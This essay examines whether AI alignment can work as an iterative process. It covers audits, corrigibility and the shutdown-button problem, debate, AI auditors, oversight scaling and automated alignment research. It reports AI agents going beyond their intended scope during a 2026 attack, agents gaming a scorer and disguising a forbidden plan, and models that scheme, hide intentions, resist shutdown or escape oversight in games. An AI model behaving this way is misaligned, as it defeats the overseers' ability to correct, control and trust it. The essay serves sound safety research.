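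Soares concedes that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so anyone who is sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He could change his mind if scientists understood intelligence better, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a turn, but he could not say exactly which levels. This makes his theory hard to test, though it could still be true. A process theorist can reasonably ask for more than one analogy before giving up on learning from experience.

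### When more attempts help

The disagreement is easier to see with a small calculation. Suppose a new system has one fatal fault, and let v be the chance that safe tests can reveal it. If they can, each round of testing has a 50% chance of finding the fault, which the developers then fix. After n rounds, the chance that they have removed the fault is v × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

| Rounds of testing | v = 100% | v = 80% | v = 60% |
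| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 88% | 70% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% | 60% |

If every fault can show up in tests, ten rounds almost guarantee success. If v is 60%, testing can never raise the chance of success above 60%. Developers who raised v to 80% would do better after three rounds than they could ever do at 60%. They might raise v with tools that examine a model's internal workings, or by practising on deliberately misaligned models, which researchers call "model organisms".

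Extra rounds therefore help only to the extent that each one tests for the fault that matters. People who trust trial and error believe v is high, while Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is low. Nobody has measured v, and a long run of successful fixes doesn't settle the question, because every fault that developers fixed was one they could detect.

### Many chances or one

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks people will get many chances to get alignment right. If they fail, he writes, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he notes that AI capability has grown exponentially but continuously, and that AI passes the human level in different skills at different times, so there is no single moment when it becomes superhuman. He expects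 accidents of increasing size long before any AI could kill everyone. He also expects people to have better AI to help defend them as the dangers grow.

Yudkowsky replied that continuous growth doesn't remove the problem, because at some point AI failures will change from ones people survive and learn from to ones that kill them. However slowly AI reaches that point, lessons learned before it still have to work after it.

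Barak answered that developers don't have to make that leap all at once. They go from each model to a slightly stronger one, and each time they can see which methods still work. For this to mislead them, a model would have to form a plan to take over, hide it, and leave a later model to carry it out. He thinks it much more likely that any tendency to scheme would grow gradually and that people would notice it.

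Another commenter described how this could go wrong. Suppose models learn to hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher one. Developers could then study scheming only in models too weak to hide it, and would have to hope that the lessons applied to stronger ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose models can hide their intentions once they can do tasks that take a skilled person a week, and can take over once they can do tasks that take a year. If the length of task they can do doubles every four months, tests would detect no scheming for nearly two years before models became able to take over.

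The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The Hugging Face attack was a large but survivable failure of the kind Barak expected, and the agents did not hide what they were doing. Großmann quotes one that noted the attack was outside its intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks and let the run continue, which is a missed shot in Barak's sense.

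Barak's exchange with his critics also narrowed the disagreement. He accepted that once AI is built into most infrastructure, the damage could reach extinction if all the models turned malicious together. But he maintains that people will have gained useful experience before they reach that point.

Some researchers have become more confident since then. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have progressed smoothly, so no single model gains a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, though even 5% would be an enormous risk. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also favours improving safeguards step by step,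 but said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on smooth progress, which a fast takeoff could disrupt. Large jumps between models would leave fewer survivable failures to learn from.

### Many safeguards at once

Developers who can't be sure of building an aligned system might still be sure of catching a misaligned one. Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025) compares this to bowling with barriers along the gutters, where even a badly aimed ball hits some pins. The plan is for "early AGI", meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

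Developers train a model and then audit it in several ways, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. When the model passes every audit, they release it gradually and keep watching. If they see a warning sign after release, they look for the cause again. If models keep failing in the same way, the developers change the plan.

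Bowman hypothesizes that this loop will usually end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that the model that passes will very probably be aligned. He expects that about half a dozen different audits, done well, would catch any dangerous model of this kind because it would have to fool all of them, though he doesn't expect any single audit to be reliable.

The risk of retraining until a model passes every audit depends on m, the chance that one training attempt produces a dangerous model, and e, the chance that a dangerous model passes every audit. If safe models always pass and attempts are independent, the model that finally passes is dangerous with probability me ÷ (me + 1 − m).

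Suppose there are six audits, each of which misses 30% of dangerous models, and their misses are unrelated. Then e, the chance that a dangerous model passes all six, is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Even if 90% of attempts produce a dangerous model, the one that passes is dangerous less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous models have a fault that none of the audits can detect. The chance that the model that passes is dangerous is then about 31% if 90% of attempts produce dangerous models, and about 5% if half do.

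So having audits that fail for different reasons matters more than having many audits, and Bowman does ask for largely independent ones. But he also notes that several of them work better when the model's written reasoning is readable. If training taught a model to keep its intentions out of that reasoning, those audits would get worse together. Models that recognise tests create a similar problem for every audit that relies on watching behaviour.

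The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that developers retrain at random. In practice, they change the training until the warning signs disappear, which can favour models that keep the fault without showing the signs. Bowman thinks excellent audits might survive thousands of rounds of this, but that if there are only two or three audits, a handful of rounds and bad luck could be enough to defeat them.

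Bowman also says that the plan will probably start to fail once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, since they might find ways past the audits that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore addresses the first critical try only for systems up to about human level, and moves the critical try to the point when people hand safety research to AI.

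Audits also do nothing unless someone acts on them, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack show.

### Safe now, at every scale, or permanently

Part of the case against alignment as an ongoing process assumes that it must make AI safe forever. Carlsmith separates several standards for solving alignment that people tend to confuse. By his own modest standard, developers have solved the problem if they have built a superintelligent AI, can safely get its main benefits, and have not lost control. This standard does not cover what happens afterwards.

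"Safety at all scales" is much stricter, because it requires that developers can safely continue to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. "Permanent safety" means that people will never lose control, either because they know how to build stronger systems safely or because nobody is building them. Carlsmith thinks aiming for permanent safety now is trying to control the future too tightly. People today do not need to solve every later problem, because safe superintelligent systems could help with the next step, or warn that they don't know how to take it safely.

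This is a good answer to anyone who rejects alignment as an ongoing process because it cannot guarantee safety for ever. It also fits the process view, whose supporters never promised a final solution. But developers would still have to get the first critical try right, since the first superintelligent system has to be safe enough to ask for help. Carlsmith also accepts that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a more reckless one is about to cause a disaster.

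If each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible error, the chance of getting through 50 generations without one is about 60%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%. A process that keeps the risk constant will eventually fail, so people who defend alignment as an ongoing process need to show that correction reduces the risk quickly enough to keep the total low.

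### Could proof replace the process?

If some errors allow no second attempt, the obvious alternative is the property view, in which developers prove that a system is aligned before anyone runs it. Großmann argues that this cannot work in general because alignment is not well defined, developers could not verify it in general even if it were, and an aligned system could still cause great harm.

The first reason is that even someone who knew exactly what people wanted would also need to know what an action would lead to. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later a new germ turns out to rely on a very similar binding, and the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Whether helping was aligned depended on a fact that nobody knew and that might not yet have been true. Judging by results doesn't solve this, because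 almost any bad result can later count as unintended.

The second reason draws on computer science results about how hard it is to check systems. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could always tell whether another program will do harm. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful only if the first stops. Checking the second program for harm would then always reveal whether the first one stops, which Turing proved impossible. Großmann cites Agarwal (2026), who applies this kind of reasoning to alignment, and Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who apply it to containing a superintelligence.

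Other problems are decidable but may take far too long to solve. The most common type of artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a checker that tried each pattern in turn would never finish. Checking even simple properties of these networks is "NP-complete", so every known general method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The general problem is harder still for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models.

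These worst-case results show that no method works quickly, or at all, on every possible system, but they don't show that any particular system is hard to check. Großmann cites *Reluplex* for the NP-completeness result, and that paper's method worked on the 300-neuron aircraft networks because it could rule out most of the patterns without trying them.

Developers have two more ways around the results. They can let a checker answer "don't know" and refuse to run anything it doesn't approve. They can also build systems that are easy to check, for instance by letting a complicated model act only through a small program that enforces a few exact rules. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow problems this way, but his conclusion is about open-ended use, where nobody can list the situations in advance.

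Testing cannot rule out rare failures, even in ordinary use. If a system passes a million tests that resemble real use, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three times in a million. If people then use it a billion times a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. This may be tolerable if the errors are reversible, but even one irreversible error is too many. The estimate also doesn't cover situations that the tests left out.

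In 2024, Dalrymple and others proposed a compromise called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, an exact definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that sets an upper bound on the risk. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption outside closed settings.

His third reason is that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe. He cites experiments in which groups of AI agents built on models trained to follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for its models) reached business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Other researchers found that the order in which agents spoke could change what a group decided. As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so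 they are suggestive at most.

Großmann concludes that safety is a continuing task, in which people keep watching AI's effects on society and reconsider which uses to allow. His case against a general proof is strong, but premise 4 still counts against the process, because quick responses and resilient institutions help only with errors that the institutions survive. His case also doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't ask for proof, and Soares calls provable guarantees for AGI silly. Yudkowsky and Soares want good reason to believe that a system won't kill most people, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show that such reason is impossible to find.

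### Systems that accept correction

Developers could also aim for corrigibility, which is narrower than alignment. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. If the first powerful system were corrigible, people could switch it off and change it, so its other faults might be reversible.

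Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose it runs a factory, values a day's production at 10 and being shut down at 0, and expects someone to press the button with a probability of 30%. Leaving the button alone gives it an expected value of 7 and disabling it gives 10, so it has a reason to disable the button. Its designers could make shutdown worth 20, but then the agent would try to get someone to press the button. If they make shutdown worth exactly 10, the agent has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to repair it if a wire breaks, or to put one on any new machine it builds. None of the designs in the paper met all of its requirements.

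Yudkowsky treats this failure as a sign that corrigibility goes against the nature of goal-directed reasoning. He compares training a capable AI to accept shutdown with training a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system may give that answer in training but revert to correct arithmetic on new sums.

The result applies most clearly to agents that pursue a single measurable goal as far as they can. Carlsmith doesn't assume advanced AI must be like this, since an AI might care only about the task in front of it, or follow rules such as not lying whatever the consequences. He hopes for systems in a "basin of corrigibility", which are safe enough to help people keep the next generation safe. He also warns that if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, making them accept correction could be a serious wrong.

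*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms's answer to Wentworth's essay on the failures of iterative design, considers whether people could reach corrigibility by trial and error. Harms imagines an AI called Yunna that is about as capable as a very clever person, runs as thousands of copies and is already roughly corrigible. Its developers are extremely careful, can read its reasoning and have trained it on many examples of accepting correction, though some of the examples contain mistakes. Harms asks whether they could get from there to a fully corrigible system.

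Harms groups five ways this could fail into three dangers. Yunna's abilities might jump suddenly, Yunna might learn to hide problems, or the developers might be confused about what corrigibility is. Thinking aloud, he puts the risks of disaster at 25%, 50% and 70% respectively. If they are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If the three dangers tended to occur together, the chance of success could rise to at most 30%, because confusion alone carries a 70% risk of disaster.

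Harms thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless, and disputes only the claim that it is certain to fail. His main reason for hope is that a roughly corrigible AI would help the developers find its own faults, which is help that Wentworth's examples lack. He also thinks corrigibility is a simpler target than human values.

Wentworth objected that training can reward only what the AI produces. Training can teach Yunna to write convincing reports of searching its own mind for faults, but trainers can't check whether it searched, and faking the reports may be easier than searching. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but a student who keeps solving new and harder problems with the teacher out of the room has probably understood. Wentworth answered that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misjudge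 how the two are related.

Harms's comparison works well for abilities, because a student can't fake a correct answer to a new problem, but less well for motives. An AI that is waiting for a better moment to resist correction would behave like one that sincerely accepts it in every test where resistance would fail. Such tests would still catch an AI that resists carelessly or too early, so Wentworth goes too far if he means that they are worthless. But they can't show what an AI would do when resistance would succeed.

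Alignment as an ongoing process depends on AI systems accepting correction. OpenAI could stop its agents in July because its staff were still able to switch them off. If AI systems resisted being switched off, people might notice an error, understand it and decide what to do, but be unable to do it. There is also no general proof that a system accepts correction, so people can trust that it does only as far as they keep testing it, with each new model and each new power they give it.

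An electricity company that lets an AI balance its grid could switch the AI off for a few hours every month and have its engineers take over. The drill would test whether the AI gives up control and whether the engineers can still manage without it. If either test fails, the mistake will be expensive to fix while the company still has people who know the work, but it may be irreversible once they have retired and nobody has replaced them.

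## Using AI systems to oversee AI systems

Premises 2 and 3 both assume that people do the correcting. Qualified people are scarce and read slowly, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once. If AI systems did part of the work, corrections might take less time, and people might be able to judge results they couldn't judge alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges, usually helped by AI, supervise stronger systems.

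### Which steps AI can speed up

AI already helps with most of the correction cycle. Monitoring software detects problems, and OpenAI wants it to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Hugging Face's agents worked out within hours how the July attack had happened. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that agents can also design training that removes a fault and then test whether it worked. AI helps least with deciding what to do, because it can draft the options in a minute but the members of a council or legislature still need time to agree.

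A regulator's correction cycle might take 12 months, with four for deciding and two for each of the other four steps. If AI makes everything except deciding ten times as fast, the cycle takes 4.8 months. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would then grow 2.3-fold during one cycle instead of eightfold. Speeding up the other steps further would help little, because deciding would still take four months. A legislature that needs three years to decide would benefit proportionally less, since its cycle would shorten only from 44 months to about 37.

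### Debate

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth. Suppose one system claims that a bridge design is safe and the other disagrees. The judge can't check the whole design, but the second system can claim that the load on one joint is too high. The first has to defend that joint, and the argument narrows until the judge only has to look up a number.

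This works only if the argument ends in something the judge can check, and Wentworth's medieval lord could check little. Experiments have also given mixed results. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it.

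That is good evidence that debate helps people more than a lone adviser does, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions that nobody had debated, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it could easily be chance.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

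Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave programming problems and logic puzzles to a strong model, asked a critic whether the answer was right, and had a weaker AI judge decide. Unlike most debaters, the critic was free to agree. It helped in three of five model pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers.

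In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues admit that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use an AI judge could test in advance whether both conditions hold. The researchers also found that one critique helped about as much as several rounds of argument, which would reduce the computation this kind of oversight needs.

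Developers can use debate to train models as well as to check answers. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. One found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. In the other, debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, much like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

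### Breaking a task into checkable parts

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a model to produce the combined answer directly. The new model can handle harder parts, so the person can start the next round with a harder question.

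*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a related idea to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The person accepts it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If that maximum is 20%, a false answer passes four checks at most 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). The maximum has to hold whatever came earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers can influence which questions the person asks next.

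Some work may not divide into parts that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split up the task and AIs debated the hard points for them. Physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. He thinks checking work at the level of the best human experts should be much easier, and may be all that people need at first.

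### Training strong models on weak supervision

Debate and decomposition are meant to improve the judge, while weak-to-strong training starts with a poor judge and relies on the stronger system to learn what the judge meant. Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. A strong model may already have learned a lot about what a correct answer looks like, so it may learn the intended task without copying all the weaker model's mistakes.

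They measure the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model instead trains on the teacher's answers and gets 80%, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two-thirds of the gap.

A weak model can also help train a stronger one by giving it comments instead of answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), criticism from a small model improved the training of a model more than twice its size, both in following instructions and in scientific reasoning. All these models are far weaker than the best people, so the experiments show that the method can work, but not that it will work for superhuman systems.

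Carlsmith suggests testing in stages whether a model trained on problems people can check will also do well on problems they can't. If people can check answers to physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on the first level and see how well it does on the second. A good result is some evidence that it will do well on the third. That evidence fails if the model is scheming, because it might do well only where people can check its answers.

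### AI auditors

An AI auditor looks for bad behaviour in another AI system. Petri, an open-source tool, acts out multi-turn scenarios to provoke the system into misbehaving, then scores the result. Because Petri runs without a person, a company can repeat the audit after every change to a model, so audits that once took weeks of staff time can become a routine part of training.

Other auditors watch systems at work. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues developed AI control, a set of methods that assume the system might be trying to get round its overseers. Developers test the monitoring by having a model play a saboteur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that developers are now applying control methods to working AI agents. It also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in its production systems. Companies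 publish little about how they train models, so some may be using these protocols privately.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Overseers will often be weaker than the systems they oversee, so it matters how quickly oversight worsens as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models play four games. In each, a Guard tries to oversee a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight.

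Engels and colleagues rated each model in both roles with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model plays perfectly.

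The table gives their estimates for overseeing a system 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which people on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimates assume that overseers use the best number of intermediate models to bridge the gap.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate | As general ability rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
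| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | Pick the right one of two answers | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay the same |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Overseers improve, escapers stay about the same |

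Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other three results but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four games therefore offer little protection at this gap, and the estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

The trends are more encouraging than the rates. In three of the games, the overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at disguising a working one.

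Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and told them to misbehave. A system with its own reasons to misbehave may act differently. The backdoors were also often obvious to people, whereas real sabotage could be spread across many files. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about present systems.

The 2026 experiments partly support the idea that more capable judges make better use of debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in their most capable pairings but not in the others. However, Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debate, even though it was a capable judge that usually had the right answer beforehand. Engels and colleagues had also found that performance hardly improved with general ability on one of their four sets of debate questions. General ability alone doesn't seem to predict how well a judge will do.

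### Automated alignment researchers

Fixing a fault in a model is usually slow because researchers have to think of a method, train a model with it, and check that the fault is gone and no new ones have appeared. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI could speed this up enough for alignment to keep pace with AI progress. In its first experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under weak supervision.

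In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten common failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, obeying disguised harmful requests, and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results.

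A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% after, the method had closed half the gap to perfect behaviour. Agents had to improve the model's results on several tests of the same failure at once, and if any test showed no improvement, the whole score was zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability was disqualified.

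For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and Petri's audits were mostly consistent with them. This is an advance on improving a single test score, because a method that only taught a model to pass particular tests would probably have failed the unseen one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

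Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could do so repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved test results and preserved general ability, so the agents had little to beat.

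Chen and colleagues still take the results to suggest that agents can search through possible repairs at a scale people cannot match. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues think people should build the tests and then refine the promising methods that agents find.

In a smaller experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Their version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. An overseer can therefore help align a slightly stronger successor, at least against faults that someone has already identified and can measure.

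The method works only on faults that someone has a test for. It may also be slower for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since each attempted repair would take days to test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Premise 2 would apply again, with automated researchers as the slower side.

### Do chains of overseers break?

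A person may be able to oversee a system slightly more capable than they are, but not one far beyond them. The usual proposal is a chain in which people check the first model, that model oversees a slightly stronger one, and so on. The chain fails if any link fails. If each link works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each link would have to work about 98% of the time.

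Supporters can reply that more links also make each one easier. In the model that Engels and colleagues use, a Guard that beats an equally able Houdini 99% of the time succeeds 50% of the time when it directly oversees a system 800 points ahead. With one intermediate model, both links hold 83% of the time, and with three, all four links hold 88% of the time.

But suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched, and the system is 400 points ahead of its overseer. Oversight then succeeds 9% of the time with one jump and only 6% with two. Chains therefore help when oversight is easier than evasion and make things worse otherwise, so developers would need to know which is easier before relying on a chain.

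Developers would have to repeat the oversight process with each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the half-life of control, the time until there is a 50% chance that people have permanently lost control. If each generation carries a 5% chance of this, the half-life is about 13.5 generations. That is more than three years if a generation lasts three months, but little more than a year if it lasts one month. Faster progress would therefore shorten the half-life even if developers oversaw each model equally well.

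Developers could strengthen each link in the chain of oversight by adding a second overseer. If each overseer misses 10% of problems, and they miss them independently, only 1% of problems get past both. A chain of five such links would then hold about 95% of the time.

### Do similar overseers miss the same errors?

The 1% figure assumes that the two overseers' misses are independent. If the overseers are identical, they miss the same problems, so 10% still get through. In general, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × c, where c is the correlation between their misses. If c is 0.5, that share is 5.5%, and all five links hold only about 75% of the time.

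*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect AI overseers to make similar mistakes. Copies of one model share everything they learned, and different models often share training data and methods. Models trained on the same human ratings may also have picked up the same human biases.

The August study of automated researchers has a form of this problem. Its monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and some had disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported came from this cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating, so the reviewer may have missed tricks that a different model would have caught, and the true rate may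 be higher.

Adding more overseers does not necessarily help either. Carro and colleagues tested groups of three to seven AI judges and found that no method of combining their views significantly improved accuracy. When the judges in a group were alike, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in an incorrect minority did, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In mixed groups, incorrect minorities switched more often. These findings support Bowman's request for largely independent audits.

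Developers can measure how often their overseers miss the same faults. Suppose they plant 200 known faults, and each of two overseers misses 20. If the misses were independent, the overseers would miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss 11, the correlation between their misses, c, is 0.5, and the second overseer adds less than an independent one would. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. The weakness of these tests is that people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

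Similar mistakes do less harm when they occur at different links of a chain than when they occur among overseers at the same link. If each of five links works 90% of the time and the links tend to fail on the same occasions, the whole chain works between 59% and 90% of the time. Even 90% is far too low when a single failure could be irreversible.

### Can people trust automated alignment research?

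Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, safety research has to be automated to keep pace. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes systems that would do all of this research, from proposing and criticising ideas to running experiments and interpreting results. People would then depend on research they had not done and might not be able to check.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think using AI to oversee AI could go badly even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They assume that each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, and that people release the next one if the estimate is low enough. They worry that the estimate could be persuasive but wrong.

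Using AI systems to oversee AI systems is difficult partly because many questions in alignment have no clear test. Researchers can measure how a model behaves in an experiment, but they have to use judgment to predict how it will behave with real power. Training on people's ratings doesn't solve this because, as Wentworth argued, it favours errors that raters miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent setting up a test might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

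Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, they may count as only one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and decomposition don't solve this, because both assume that someone can easily combine the answers to the parts.

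Carlsmith accepts much of this but is more hopeful. He divides research into work that aims to improve a metric, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Scientists have a good record of judging ordinary science, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is of that kind. Automated researchers could do that research first and use it to improve the methods people need for judging the rest. For instance, they could run thousands of experiments on debate before anyone relies on debate to settle a conceptual question.

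The August study fits Carlsmith's plan, since its agents worked on problems that had tests to check their answers. It doesn't rebut Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with problems that lack those tests. Their argument is theoretical, though, and they don't estimate how often such errors would occur or how much worse AI would be than human researchers, who also share assumptions. Both sides could learn more by giving agents old research questions that have since been answered, as Bowkis and colleagues recommend.

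Research that makes AI more capable may be easier to automate than research that makes it safe. A reader of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* commented that companies can judge capabilities by objective results such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement. Carlsmith replied in part that many other industries need AI to do work that is hard to evaluate, so companies will spend heavily on solving that problem. But he noted that companies can usually repeat a failed training run, while they might not get a second attempt after a mistake in a safety assessment. If safety work stays harder to check, AI would speed up both kinds of research, but alignment would still fall further behind.

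Scheming would make all this harder. A scheming AI might sabotage research or hold back its best ideas, and Carlsmith thinks it would be frightening to rely on getting good safety research from such a system. Bowman hopes early AGI systems will do much of the safety research, but this depends on a period in which people can still roughly follow their work. In an earlier checklist of goals for Anthropic, he warned that this period might end abruptly if AI research sped up too much. The period has to last long enough to be useful, and slow AI progress would help with that more than better monitoring would.

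### AI help for regulators and public debate

Most of these methods are for AI companies, but a public agency could use them too. In Illinois, auditors will visit large developers once a year. A state agency could instead run an automated audit of each new model in a week. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 4% in a week and eightfold in a year. AI could also compare each incident report with earlier ones as it came in, which might have connected the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed before July.

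The agency would need legislators to grant it access to the models. If it audited a company's model using one of that company's own models, the two might share blind spots, and the company would have an interest in which faults the audit found. The agency could use models from several developers and keep some of its test cases secret.

AI could also help people argue about what to do. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second AI system follows a person's conversation with a possibly manipulative AI and can privately advise the person. It cannot block the other system's messages, so the person still decides what to believe. A legislator could use a similar adviser when a company's AI is lobbying for a weaker rule, as long as the adviser is independent of the lobbyist.

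Groups of people may get more from AI debates than individuals do. When Carro and colleagues combined several human judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, their best result for people. A panel of citizens or regulators could vote on whether a model is safe to release after hearing two AI systems debate the question. But 65% accuracy on questions with two possible answers would still be too low for an irreversible decision.

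Officials also have too much to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could replace a large body of research with a few new results that contain most of the same information. Another agent would try to predict the original findings from the short version, and how well it did would show how much information had been lost. People could then examine the short version properly. They would still have to trust that the AI had left out nothing important, but this is easier to test than most things they would have to take on trust.

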